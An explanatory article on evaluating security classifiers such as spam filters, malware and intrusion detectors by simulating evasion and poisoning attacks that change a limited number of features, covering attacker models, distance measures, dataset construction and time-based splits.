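# Testing a classifier's security by simulating attacks that change a limited number of features

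## What the test measures and why ordinary testing cannot measure it

A security classifier is a program that sorts incoming items into malicious samples, which it should block, and legitimate samples, which it should let through. Common examples are spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors, many of which learn the distinction from labelled data. Unlike a program that reads postcodes, a security classifier faces people who change their malicious samples to get past it when it starts to block them.

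Testing by simulated attack measures how well a classifier withstands attack before it is deployed. The tester acts as the attacker, changing malicious samples in the ways that most harm the classifier's performance, with a limit on how many features may change in each sample. The tester then raises the limit step by step and plots the share of malicious samples the classifier still catches. The method developed around spam filtering, which is still the easiest example for explaining how it works.

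### A spam filter as a sum of weights

Take a filter that decides from the words in an email. It has a fixed vocabulary of n words, and it turns each email into a feature vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), in which xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. How often the word occurs, and where, drops out. Training gives every word a weight wᵢ, positive for words that point to spam and negative for words that point to legitimate mail, along with a constant w₀. The filter adds up the weights of the words present:

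g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This score is the discriminant function, g(x). The filter labels an email malicious when g(x) is zero or more, and legitimate when it is below zero. Changing w₀ has the same effect as moving this threshold.

The weights depend on the learning algorithm. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek call naive Bayes the most popular kind of filter. It gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam gets a weight of log(1/3), about −1.1. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines, two other standard methods, choose the weights by different criteria but produce the same kind of sum. For classifiers that don't use a sum, g is a more complicated function, but its value is still compared with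 zero.

Two rates describe how well the filter does. The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that it labels malicious, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate samples that it wrongly labels malicious. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate next to it. Lowd and Meek set each of their filters to a false positive rate of 10% before comparing what got through. (That is a lot of lost mail. They put some of it down to users who had labelled their messages wrongly.)

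An evasion attack changes a malicious sample after training so that the classifier labels it legitimate. An attacker can change the word filter's features in only two ways. Misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" switches a feature from 1 to 0 (the example comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues' 2014 paper, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*). Adding an innocent word at the bottom of the message switches a feature from 0 to 1. The Hamming distance between the old and new vectors is the number of positions in which they differ, and the budget k (n_max in the founding papers) is the largest Hamming distance that the simulated attacker may use on any one sample. The resulting vector is called an attack sample. Because the filter uses only the vector, the tester can flip the ones and zeros directly without rewriting an email.

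### Why cross-validation misses the attacker

Designers usually estimate how a classifier will perform by cross-validation. They divide the collected data into parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. The average result is a fair forecast if later data resemble the collected data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli call this the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, an April 2014 journal article that sets out the simulation method in full. The assumption does little harm for postcodes, but putting a spam filter to work changes the data, because spammers adjust to it. Cross-validation cannot measure the effect of that adjustment, because its training and test parts both come from the same old email.

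Attacks collected in the past do not show how well a new classifier will resist attacks aimed at it. *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) gives two reasons. In some applications, the collected malicious samples contain no evasion at all. The training data for a standard fingerprint system, for example, include no fake fingerprints. In others, such as spam filtering, the samples do contain attacks, including misspellings and padding, but spammers made them to get past the filter that was running when the mail was collected. A new filter has different weights, so it is vulnerable to different words. The article's experiments used TREC 2007, a public corpus of 75,419 emails from April to July 2007, which has this second limitation. Even if a new filter catches all the spam in that corpus, it has been tested only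 against tricks aimed at other filters.

Legitimate mail also changes over time without an attacker, and cross-validation handles that badly too. Biggio and colleagues note in the 2014 article, however, that the tester in that case wants to know how quickly a classifier recovers after the change. A security test is meant to find the damaging change before deployment.

Designers usually wait for real attacks and then retrain the classifier on them, a cycle known as the reactive arms race. Biggio and colleagues give the example of image spam in their chapter on support vector machines. In 2006, spammers began putting their text into images to evade filters that read words. Designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which worked against both defenses, and researchers trained classifiers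 on visual features. The volume of image spam later fell, but it is debatable how much the filters contributed, since the images also took more time to make and more bandwidth to send.

The proactive alternative is to go through some of those rounds at the design stage. The designer guesses the next attack, simulates it, measures the damage and changes the design if the damage is bad. This mostly delays attackers, who need more time and skill to find a way through, and it does nothing about attacks that nobody thought of. Reacting isn't always the weaker strategy. The same chapter mentions abstract models in which a learner that updates itself as attacks arrive can compete with a proactive defence, and Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining worked well against their own attacks. Still, even a designer who retrains frequently has to choose a filter to start with,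 and cross-validation doesn't measure how the candidates differ under attack.

### The test

The tester trains the classifier on the original training data, then changes up to k features of each malicious sample in the test set, choosing the changes that most harm detection. Legitimate samples stay unchanged. The tester measures performance on the altered test set and repeats the process with larger values of k until detection collapses or k exceeds the number of features a real attacker could change. A plot of performance against k is the degradation curve.

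At k = 0 the attacker changes nothing, so the test set is the original one and the leftmost point on the curve is the ordinary test result. As k increases with the threshold fixed, the false positive rate stays the same because no legitimate sample changes, and only the detection rate gets worse.

A designer hopes that performance will fall slowly as k grows, without collapsing after the first few changes. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2010 that "the more graceful its decrease, the more robust the classifier". Two invented filters with a vocabulary of six words show how this decrease can differ between classifiers that score the same in ordinary testing.

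| Word | Weight in filter A | Weight in filter B |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| pills | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| offer | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| meeting | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| thesis | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| regards | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| constant w₀ | −1.0 | −0.5 |

One spam email contains "cheap", "pills" and "offer", a second contains "pills" and "offer", and a third contains "cheap" and "regards". Filter A scores them 3.3, 1.3 and 0.4, and filter B scores them 3.1, 1.9 and 0.1. All the scores are above zero, so both filters catch all three emails. An attacker who knows every weight then makes one change per email (k = 1). Against filter A, adding "thesis" lowers the second email's score to −0.3 and hiding "cheap" lowers the third's to −1.6, so both get through. The first email still scores 1.3 with "cheap" hidden, but it gets through if the attacker also adds "thesis" (k = 2). Filter B misses only the third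 email at k = 1, the second as well at k = 2, and all three at k = 3. As k increases from 0, the detection rate goes from 100% to 33% to 0% for filter A, and from 100% to 67% to 33% to 0% for filter B.

Filter B withstands more changes because it spreads its weight over more words, so no single change helps the attacker very much. Real filters can also differ in this way. The 2014 article compares eight that performed very similarly at k = 0 but lost performance at very different rates under attack.

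All of this concerns samples that reach the classifier after training. An attacker may also be able to contaminate the training data, which is usually called poisoning. (Researchers call attacks on the trained classifier exploratory and attacks on the learning causative.) For example, an intrusion detector may build its model of normal traffic from whatever traffic it receives. While it is collecting that traffic, an attacker can send harmless packets with the same byte statistics as a planned intrusion, and the detector learns to treat such packets as normal. A degradation curve over k doesn't measure this danger, because it is computed with clean training data. To simulate this attack, Biggio and colleagues had to alter the training set and retrain the detector for every attack strength. They measured strength as the fraction of the training data under the attacker's control, up to one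 half.

### From one-off tests to a general procedure

People simulated attacks on spam filters well before there was a general method for doing so. In 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added between 10 and 400 random words to one short spam message, making 1,000 variants at each word count. They tested the variants on two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure". CRM114 let none through. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 variants legitimate and the rest unsure. Words from a dictionary were less effective, and even 400 of them got only 858 variants through.

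The results depended a good deal on the set-up. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a message to the SpamBayes developers' list, reran the common-word test with mail from the same public archives. With ten added words, only 142 variants were still labelled as spam, whereas Wittel and Wu had found all 1,000 still caught. With 100 words, 781 got through, compared with 943 in their test. The unaltered message scored about 0.93 in Meyer's run and 1.0 in theirs, so it started with a smaller margin in Meyer's. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), which discusses padding spam with harmless words, relayed another criticism of Wittel and Wu's test, that the emails had minimal header information. Wittel and Wu had themselves asked for a larger test.

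In 2005, Lowd and Meek tested two spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), trained on half a million labelled Hotmail messages. They estimated how many words an attacker would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker guessing from public word lists needed 150 or fewer, and one who could send test messages to the filter needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to these filters, the opposite of the SpamBayes result. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes in the ordinary test. It also had more extreme weights, and Lowd and Meek took this as a sign that it was more susceptible to attack, though naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat by guessing.

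*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) explicitly considers the worst case within a fixed budget. It modifies the support vector machine to train against an opponent who deletes the most harmful features from each sample, up to a limit of K. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Globerson and Roweis trained on intact images and tested with 0 to 150 pixels deleted, in steps of 25, which is already close to the later procedure. However, a spammer can add features as well as delete them, and the paper was as concerned with dead camera pixels as with deliberate attacks. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009), as Biggio and colleagues summarise it, proposed spreading weight as evenly as possible over the features, as filter B does, so that the attacker has to change more of them. This may reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered mail.

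Biggio, Fumera and Roli, at the University of Cagliari in Italy, took up that proposal in 2010. They wanted to know whether combining many classifiers would even out the weights, and needed a way to measure whether this made a filter harder to evade. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), their conference paper, used an evaluation method that its abstract describes as still in development. Their journal article of the same year gives the version for linear filters with binary features, and the 2014 article gives the general procedure, with worked cases in spam filtering, biometric authentication and intrusion detection. They objected that designers could not reuse the earlier tests, because each relied on knowledge of one application and one attack. The 2014 procedure starts from an explicit description of the attacker and derives the changes to the samples from it.

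## Defining the attacker: goal, knowledge and permitted changes

The same classifier can look strong or weak depending on what the tester allows the simulated attacker to do, so the tester should write down those assumptions before running any attacks. The 2014 framework of Biggio and colleagues describes an attacker by goal, knowledge of the classifier, and capability, meaning which data the attacker can change and by how much. For their spam-filter test, they specified these as follows.

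| Choice to write down | Spam-filter test of 2014 |
|---|---|
| Goal | get as much spam as possible labelled legitimate |
| Knowledge: training data | makes no difference here |
| Knowledge: features | the whole vocabulary |
| Knowledge: learning algorithm and type of classifier | full |
| Knowledge: parameters | every weight and the threshold |
| Knowledge: feedback from the classifier | makes no difference here |
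| Capability: stage of the attack | after training only |
| Capability: proportions of the two classes | no change |
| Capability: samples | every malicious sample, no legitimate ones |
| Capability: features | any word, up to k words per email |

Training data and feedback make no difference because an attacker who already has every weight learns nothing more from them. The class proportions also matter little. A spammer could change them by sending more spam, but the tester computes the detection rate only on spam and the false positive rate only on legitimate email, so neither rate would change.

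Results are hard to interpret without the entry for samples. Bhusal and Rastogi (2022) built a linear classifier from 12,000 legitimate and 550 malicious apps for *Adversarial Patterns*, a survey of attacks on Android malware classifiers, and reported that changing 12 features halved its accuracy. Only about 4% of those apps are malicious, so changes to them alone could not halve accuracy over the whole collection. The figure presumably covers only the attacked apps, which would make it a detection rate.

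### Getting through, or getting through by a wide margin

The framework also covers attackers who want the classifier to block legitimate users or give away confidential information. An evasion test leaves both aside, but there are still two ways to state its goal. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, look for the cheapest change that works:

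minimise c(x′, x) subject to g(x′) < 0

Here x is the original sample, x′ is the changed one, and c(x′, x) is the cost of changing x into x′. If the features are all 0 or 1 and the cost is the Hamming distance, the minimum cost is the minimum evasion count. The average of this count over all malicious samples is a security measure called hardness of evasion. In the earlier example, it is 1.33 changes for filter A and 2 for filter B.

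The alternative is to fix the budget and look for the lowest score:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ k

where d is the chosen distance. Biggio and colleagues prefer this version in their chapter on support vector machines, because an attack that only just crosses the line is easy to undo. Against filter A, an attacker who only wants to get the email with "pills" and "offer" through can stop after adding "thesis", at a score of −0.3. A designer who lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.5 catches the email again, probably at the price of some extra false positives. An attacker who has a budget of 2 and wants the lowest possible score also hides "pills". That brings the score down to −1.8, well out of reach of the new threshold.

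At a fixed threshold, both goals give the same detection rate at every k, because a sample's lowest score within k changes is below zero exactly when its minimum evasion count is k or less. The goals differ once the tester considers other thresholds.

Pushing the classifier's score as low as possible isn't always realistic either. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) compared two attacks using Android malware. One stopped at the decision boundary, and the other continued until the app scored like a typical legitimate app. They saw no point in going further, because extra changes might only make the app look more suspicious.

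### Should the attacker know everything?

The attacker in the spam test has perfect knowledge of the filter, including its weights, which makes this a white-box attack. Real spammers rarely have a filter's weights. The support vector machine chapter describes a more limited attacker, who knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the trained weights. This attacker collects samples, has the real classifier label them if it can be queried, trains a substitute classifier (a surrogate) on them, and designs the attack against the surrogate. In the chapter's tests on malicious PDF files, this attack was only slightly less effective than one with perfect knowledge.

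The main argument for assuming the attacker has full knowledge is that it gives a lower bound on the classifier's security. With the same budget and permitted changes, an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage. Pierazzi and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A classifier that is safe only while its weights stay private may fail suddenly when they leak, and the designer has little control over when that happens.

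However, Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic. A designer might give up accuracy on ordinary mail to resist an attack that nobody can mount. Some systems also keep part of their workings secret. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) give the example of credit scoring in *TabularBench*, a benchmark for classifiers that work on tables of features. Applicants fill in some fields, and the lender computes others from them using internal methods that applicants never see.

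Assuming full knowledge is still the better starting point, because if the assumption is wrong, it overestimates the attacker, and the tester can repeat the test afterwards with a less informed one. In the credit example, it also makes sense to describe the lender's fields mainly by whether applicants can change them, since a leak could reveal the fields but would not let applicants edit them.

### What counts as one change

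Counting changes gets harder when the features are quantities, such as the number of times a word occurs, instead of ones and zeros. A plain count of changed features treats a rise from 0 to 1 the same as a rise from 0 to 1,000.

A single action can also alter several features. If a filter's vocabulary contains both "cheap" and "che4p", a spammer who changes "cheap" to "che4p" switches one feature off and another on, so editing one word produces a Hamming distance of 2.

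Suppose a filter records how often each word occurs, and a spammer adds five words to an email. The tester could count this as one change or five.

| Addition to the email | Features changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Separate edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "regards" in five places | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| five different words in five places | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 | 5 |
| five different words in one pasted sign-off | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |

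L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ is the size of the largest change. If the last two rows involve the same five distinct words, they produce identical feature vectors, so no distance between vectors can distinguish them, even though one takes five edits and the other takes one.

The PDF tests in the support vector machine chapter resemble the first row. The features were counts of keywords in the file, and Biggio and colleagues limited the total number of added keywords, an L1 distance, to between 0 and 50. Against a linear classifier, the best attack keeps adding the same keyword until its count reaches a cap (set at 100, near the 95th percentile in the data), then moves on to another. Five to ten additions were almost always enough. Many of those attacks would have a distance of 1 if it were measured by the number of features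 changed.

A plain count of changed features suits cases where the attacker's burden depends on how many items change, as with words that are either present or absent. L1 is better when the burden grows with the amount of change, for example when every added object makes a file bigger and slower to send. L∞ puts the same limit on the change to each feature but no limit on how many features change. This suits faint noise spread across an image, but it is useless for yes-or-no features, because the distance is 1 whether the attacker flips one or all of them. L2 penalizes one large change more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Both L1 and L2 also depend on units. A file size in bytes would outweigh a count of links unless the tester put the two on a common scale.

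Researchers often choose a standard distance without much justification, a practice that Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) criticize in work on images in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They also object to using L0 for images because it counts pixel changes too small for anyone to notice. In their experiments, distances between L1 and L2, with exponents of 1.3 to 1.5, gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

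That result doesn't carry over to word lists, but researchers also use default distance measures for data other than images. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a companion paper to TabularBench, notes that attacks on tabular data may have to get past a human who checks cases by hand. It still uses L2, the most established distance, because nobody had compared the alternatives with human judgement.

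### Weighted costs

Some changes are harder for an attacker than others, and weights can express this:

cost(x, x′) = c₁|x′₁ − x₁| + c₂|x′₂ − x₂| + … + cₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|

Each cᵢ is the weight given to changing feature i by one unit. If all the weights are 1, the weighted sum is the L1 distance, which for yes-or-no features equals the number of features changed.

Which attack is best can depend on how heavily each change is penalised. For the email with "cheap", "pills" and "offer", the attack on filter A that changes the fewest features hides "cheap" and adds "thesis". Now suppose that adding a word carries a penalty of 1 and hiding one carries a penalty of 3, because a misspelt sales pitch sells less. The two-word attack then has a total penalty of 4. Adding "thesis", "meeting" and "regards" also works, bringing the score to −0.1, and has a total penalty of only 3, although it changes three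 features instead of two.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, also consider how much an attacker gains from a successful attack, since a fraudster might spend more on disguising a large payment than a small one. They found that in some scenarios, models trained against an attacker with a fixed cost limit were poorly protected against one who weighs costs against gains.

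It is hard to choose weights that reflect how difficult each feature is for an attacker to change. A tester who sets them too high for a classifier's weak features will make the classifier look safer than it is. A plain count of changed features is cruder, but its assumptions are clear, so it is worth reporting next to any weighted result.

### Changes that the attacker cannot make

Many attackers can add content but not remove it. It is easy to insert objects into a PDF file but difficult to remove embedded ones without corrupting the file, so the simulated attacker in the PDF tests could only increase the keyword counts. Bhusal and Rastogi likewise allowed features to change only from 0 to 1.

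Such a rule can matter a lot. If spammers can only add words, filter A still misses all three example emails, but at k = 3 instead of k = 2. Filter B, however, always catches the email with "cheap", "pills" and "offer", because adding all three innocent words only lowers the email's score from 3.1 to 0.3, and the vocabulary has no other innocent words. Filter B's detection rate therefore stops falling at 33%, however large the budget.

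An attacker cannot change some features at all. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (2025) gives age and blood type as examples, and in TabularBench's credit data the attacker cannot change 19 features that the lender controls.

Other features depend on each other. The hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. TabularBench has 14 such rules for its phishing data and 360 for its data on botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers). Some of the botnet rules come from network standards, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. Others reflect limits on what the attacker can do, such as being unable to reduce the number of connections.

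TabularBench's attack searches for vectors that obey these rules, and a check afterwards discards any that don't. A discarded vector counts as a failed attack, and the sample reverts to its original form, which the classifier had labelled correctly. On the phishing data, the attack reduced the accuracies of five neural networks with ordinary training from between 92.5% and 94.4% to between 8.9% and 58.0%.

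For models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to an attack that ignored the rules on permitted changes and resistance to one that obeyed them. They warn that ignoring the rules makes a model look more robust than it is, which can happen when the search keeps ending on vectors that break the rules and a later check discards them. If the tester also leaves out that check, the test may understate robustness by counting evasions that no attacker could carry out.

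The rules can also be wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* counts 14 studies that wrote them by hand from expert knowledge. Incomplete rules allow impossible samples. Rules that are too strict are worse in a security test, because they exclude attacks that would work and make the classifier look safer than it is.

### Vectors and real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues call the real objects, such as emails, apps and PDF files, the problem space. The feature space contains the vectors that the classifier receives. Converting an email to its vector is easy, but converting a vector back to an email is often impossible, because many emails share the same vector and some vectors belong to no real object.

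Some combinations of features are plainly impossible, such as a web address with "http" and no slash. More often, each feature is possible, but the attacker cannot produce that exact combination from that particular sample. For example, adding a function call to a program may also require valid parameters and imported libraries, which switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. An attacker who tries to change the feature vector x by δ gets x + δ + η, where η stands for the side effects and can raise or lower the classifier's score.

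A vector may also match a real object that is no use to the attacker. For example, an email without any of the spammer's words gets through the filter easily but won't sell anything. Modified malware has to keep working, and there is no general procedure for deciding whether two programs do the same thing. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count a program's function as preserved if the original and modified versions both pass a set of tests. They also require that the modified object looks plausible to a person and survives routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. A tester who works only with vectors can approximate some of these requirements, for example by forbidding the removal of features, but not all of them.

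Testing on feature vectors is still informative. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if there is an attack in feature space that obeys the constraints implied by real-world limits. If a complete search of the permitted vectors finds no evasion, there is no real evasion either. Finding an evading vector doesn't prove that a real attack exists, because the attacker may be unable to build an object with that vector. A feature-space test is therefore pessimistic, provided that it permits every change a real attacker could make.

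A limit on the number of changed features can exclude attacks that are easy to carry out. If a single addition to an app introduces thirty features, a limit of k = 10 excludes it, even though it may take very little work. Pierazzi and colleagues consider such limits less relevant for real software than for feature vectors. A tester who still uses one should treat k as a rough measure of effort and include values large enough to cover such additions.

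### Choosing the range of k

The largest k to test depends on how many features a real attacker could realistically change. In the 2014 test, all eight spam filters missed every spam email once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter. Hiding 50 words would ruin most advertisements, but adding 50 at the bottom takes almost no effort, and Lowd and Meek considered attacks that added many more. For spam, it therefore seems sensible to set a low limit on hidden words and a much higher one on added words.

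Testing at a single budget can be misleading. At TabularBench's standard L2 budget of 0.5, the neural network TabNet, trained on attacked samples, kept an accuracy of 91.8% on the phishing data. At a budget of 5, its accuracy was 0%, while a version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40%.

A budget can also be too small to test a classifier's security. With ordinary training, the benchmark's malware detectors kept accuracies of 93% to 97% under attack, and Simonetto and colleagues describe them as completely robust. But many of the 24,222 features concern the libraries and functions that a program imports. If these are yes-or-no features coded as 0 or 1, flipping one moves the input an L2 distance of 1, twice the standard budget, so the attacker could not have changed any of them. In that case, the high accuracies may be due more to the budget than to the detectors.

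For each distance, Duhme and colleagues aim for the amount of change that cuts a model's accuracy to a third of its normal value. This lets them compare distances fairly, but it would be circular in a security test, where the tester wants to find out how much change does that damage. Without a good estimate of how many features attackers can realistically change, the tester can keep raising k until detection collapses, then ask people who know the attackers whether that many changes would be practical.

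## Building the training and testing sets

Next, the tester must use the description of the attacker to build a training set and a testing set, each with the right proportion of attack samples. This is easy for the spam filter because the attacker changes only the test spam. It takes more care when the attacker disguises only some of the spam or gets attack samples into the training data. The 2014 framework of Biggio and colleagues covers all these cases with one formula and a short sampling algorithm.

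### A model of data under attack

The model describes each sample by three variables. Y is its class, legitimate (L) or malicious (M). A records whether an attacker has changed it, true (T) or false (F). X is the feature vector that the classifier receives. The probability of any combination of the three is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

Here p(Y) is the share of each class in the data, p(A|Y) is the share of that class that the attacker changes, and p(X|Y, A) is the distribution of feature vectors in the resulting group. There are four possible groups, since samples of either class can be attacked or untouched. In an evasion test, the group of attacked legitimate samples is empty.

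The model keeps the stationarity assumption of cross-validation only for samples that the attacker leaves alone. Attack samples have a distribution of their own, so each class is a mixture:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y)

The tester specifies the model separately for the training and test data, because an attacker may be able to reach only one of them. The distribution of attack samples rarely has a formula, so the tester can run the simulated attack on a collection of malicious samples and use the resulting pool in place of the distribution. The model can also cover several kinds of attack at once, with a separate A for each, and legitimate data that drift over time.

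### Drawing a data set

The algorithm builds a training or test set of n samples as follows.

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 n times.
3. Draw a class y from p(Y).
4. Draw a, attacked or untouched, from p(A|Y=y).
5. Draw a feature vector x from the formula for p(X|Y=y, A=a), if there is one. Otherwise, pick a vector at random from the pool for that class and attack status, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
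6. Add x to the set with the label y.
7. Return the finished set.

Step 6 stores each sample's class but not whether the sample was attacked. The tester should record this separately in order to report separate detection rates for attacked and untouched samples. The tester should also divide the collected data into training and test portions before running the algorithm, then run it on each portion. Step 5 can pick the same vector repeatedly, so dividing the data afterwards could put copies of one sample in both portions.

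If a test set has 10,000 samples, half of them malicious, and the attacker changes 40% of the malicious ones, the algorithm should draw about 5,000 legitimate samples, 3,000 untouched malicious samples and 2,000 attack samples. If the classifier detects 98% of the untouched malicious samples and 30% of the attack samples, it catches 2,940 + 600 = 3,540 of the 5,000 malicious samples, a detection rate of 70.8%.

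This result depends heavily on the guess that the attacker changes 40% of the malicious samples. If the attacker changed only 10%, the same classifier would detect 91.2% of the malicious samples. The overall detection rate is a weighted average of the rates for unchanged samples (98%) and changed samples (30%), so a tester who has measured those two rates can calculate the overall rate for any share of changed samples instead of guessing one.

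The calculation also assumes that the attacker picks samples at random, since the model gives the untouched samples the same distribution as the collected data. A spammer who knows the filter can instead pick samples that will get through only if changed. If the attacker changed all 5,000 malicious samples, 3,500 would get through, including the 100 that the filter misses even when unchanged. An attacker who can change only 2,000 samples could pick them all from the other 3,400, and every one would get through. The detection rate would then be 58% instead of 70.8%.

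A worst-case test avoids both guesses by attacking every malicious sample, so that p(A=T|M) = 1. In the example, the detection rate is then 30%. The assumption is realistic for spam, since a spammer with a program that disguises one message can run it on all of them. The tester can then change each malicious test sample once instead of drawing samples at random. Drawing 5,000 times from a pool of 5,000 leaves out about 37% of the pool and repeats other samples, which only adds noise.

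The class proportions, p(Y), affect how many alarms are false. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) sets out a test protocol for Windows malware that starts with test data that are half malware, then repeats the measurements at more realistic ratios, including one malicious file to 55 legitimate ones. At that ratio, a detector with a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 55 false alarms for every 98 real ones. If an attack cuts the detection rate to 30%, there are 55 false alarms for every 30 real ones, compared with only one for every 30 on balanced data.

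### Two experiments outside spam filtering

Biggio and colleagues applied the model to three systems, and the main differences lie in which data the attacker reaches.

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples in the training data | none | none | 0% to 50% of the set |
| Malicious test samples attacked | all | all | none |
| Source of the attack samples | test spam with up to k words changed | impostors' scores with one score replaced | copies of the test intrusions |

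The biometric system compares a visitor's face and fingerprint with stored records of the person the visitor claims to be. Each comparison produces a matching score, and these two scores are the sample's only features. Impostors are the malicious class. The system estimates how likely the two scores would be for a genuine user and for an impostor, divides the first likelihood by the second, and admits the visitor if the ratio is high enough.

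Many people believed that such a system was safer than a face or fingerprint check alone, because an impostor would have to fake both. To test this, Biggio and colleagues simulated impostors who fake only one, a budget of k = 1. They did this without making any fake fingerprints, by replacing each impostor's fingerprint score in the test set with that of a randomly chosen genuine user, as if the fake were perfect. They then did the same with the face scores. The data came from 517 people and contained 517 genuine pairs of scores and 266,772 impostor pairs, of which 80% went into training.

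At a threshold that admits 90% of genuine users, the system wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors in the ordinary test. It accepted about 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face and about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint. This is partly because the system treats face and fingerprint as independent and multiplies a ratio for each to get the overall ratio, so a very good fingerprint match can outweigh a poor face match. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that perfect fakes may be too pessimistic an assumption. Even so, a designer relying on the ordinary test would not have known that one good fake might be enough.

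The intrusion experiment simulates the poisoning attack described earlier, which contaminates the training data but not the test data. The detector's features are the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in each packet. Shuffling the bytes of an intrusion packet stops the intrusion from working but doesn't change these frequencies, so an attacker can make a harmless packet that has the same feature values as a planned intrusion.

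The clean training set contained 20,000 normal packets from one day, and the test set contained 20,000 from the next day plus 205 known intrusions. To contaminate the training set, Biggio and colleagues drew attack samples with replacement from the feature vectors of those 205 intrusions. The largest contaminated training set had 40,000 packets, half of them attack samples. They reused test samples deliberately to simulate the best case for the attacker, though doing so would normally be a serious mistake.

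The experiment compared two values of γ, a setting that controls how closely the detector follows individual training packets. With no attack samples in the training data, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it did worse once attack samples made up about 1% of the data, or roughly 200 packets. With γ = 0.01, performance stayed almost the same until the share passed 30%, and then fell only slightly. With γ = 0.5, the detector builds a narrow peak of "normal" around each training packet, so a few copies of an intrusion are enough to make that intrusion look normal.

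### Splitting by time

The tester also has to decide how to split the collected samples between training and testing. A random split lets the classifier train on samples newer than those in the test set, which no deployed classifier can do. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this temporal bias. A random split can still show how well a classifier handles data like its training data, but the tester needs to split by time to support a claim about future performance. Biggio and colleagues trained their spam filters on the first 10,000 emails in the corpus and tested them on the next 10,000.

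In recent studies of Android malware, classifiers were less accurate when the training and testing sets were split by time rather than at random. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found this when sorting malware into types, whichever features the classifier used, and *AndroTruth* (2025) reports a substantial drop when sorting it into families. These studies measured ordinary accuracy, but someone testing security also needs to know whether the split changes the classifier's measured resistance to attack.

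*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) has evidence on this from three network intrusion detectors: a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and a neural network. In the temporal split, each detector was trained on the earliest 70% of every type of traffic and tested on the rest. The robustness figures are for the worst case across three attacks with a limited budget.

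| Detector | Detection, random split | Detection, split by time | Robustness, random split | Robustness, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 80.3% |

For all three detectors, splitting the data by time rather than at random reduced robustness more than it reduced ordinary detection. The neural network lost 3.7 points of detection and 10.6 points of robustness. A random split may therefore make a degradation curve fall too slowly, as well as start too high. However, this evidence comes from a single data set, and the test traffic was only from later in the same recordings. A classifier that has been in use for a year would probably face larger changes.

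Detectors can score differently on two data sets even when both are ordered by time. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android data sets that both follow the rules of TESSERACT, an established framework for evaluating malware classifiers over time. Five detectors all scored higher on one data set than on the other, even over the same years, 2014 to 2018. The data sets differed, among other things, in how they dated apps. One used the date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The other used the date on the app's code file, which attackers can easily edit and which Android's standard build tools have removed by default since 2016. To model a particular app market, Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app was uploaded to that market.

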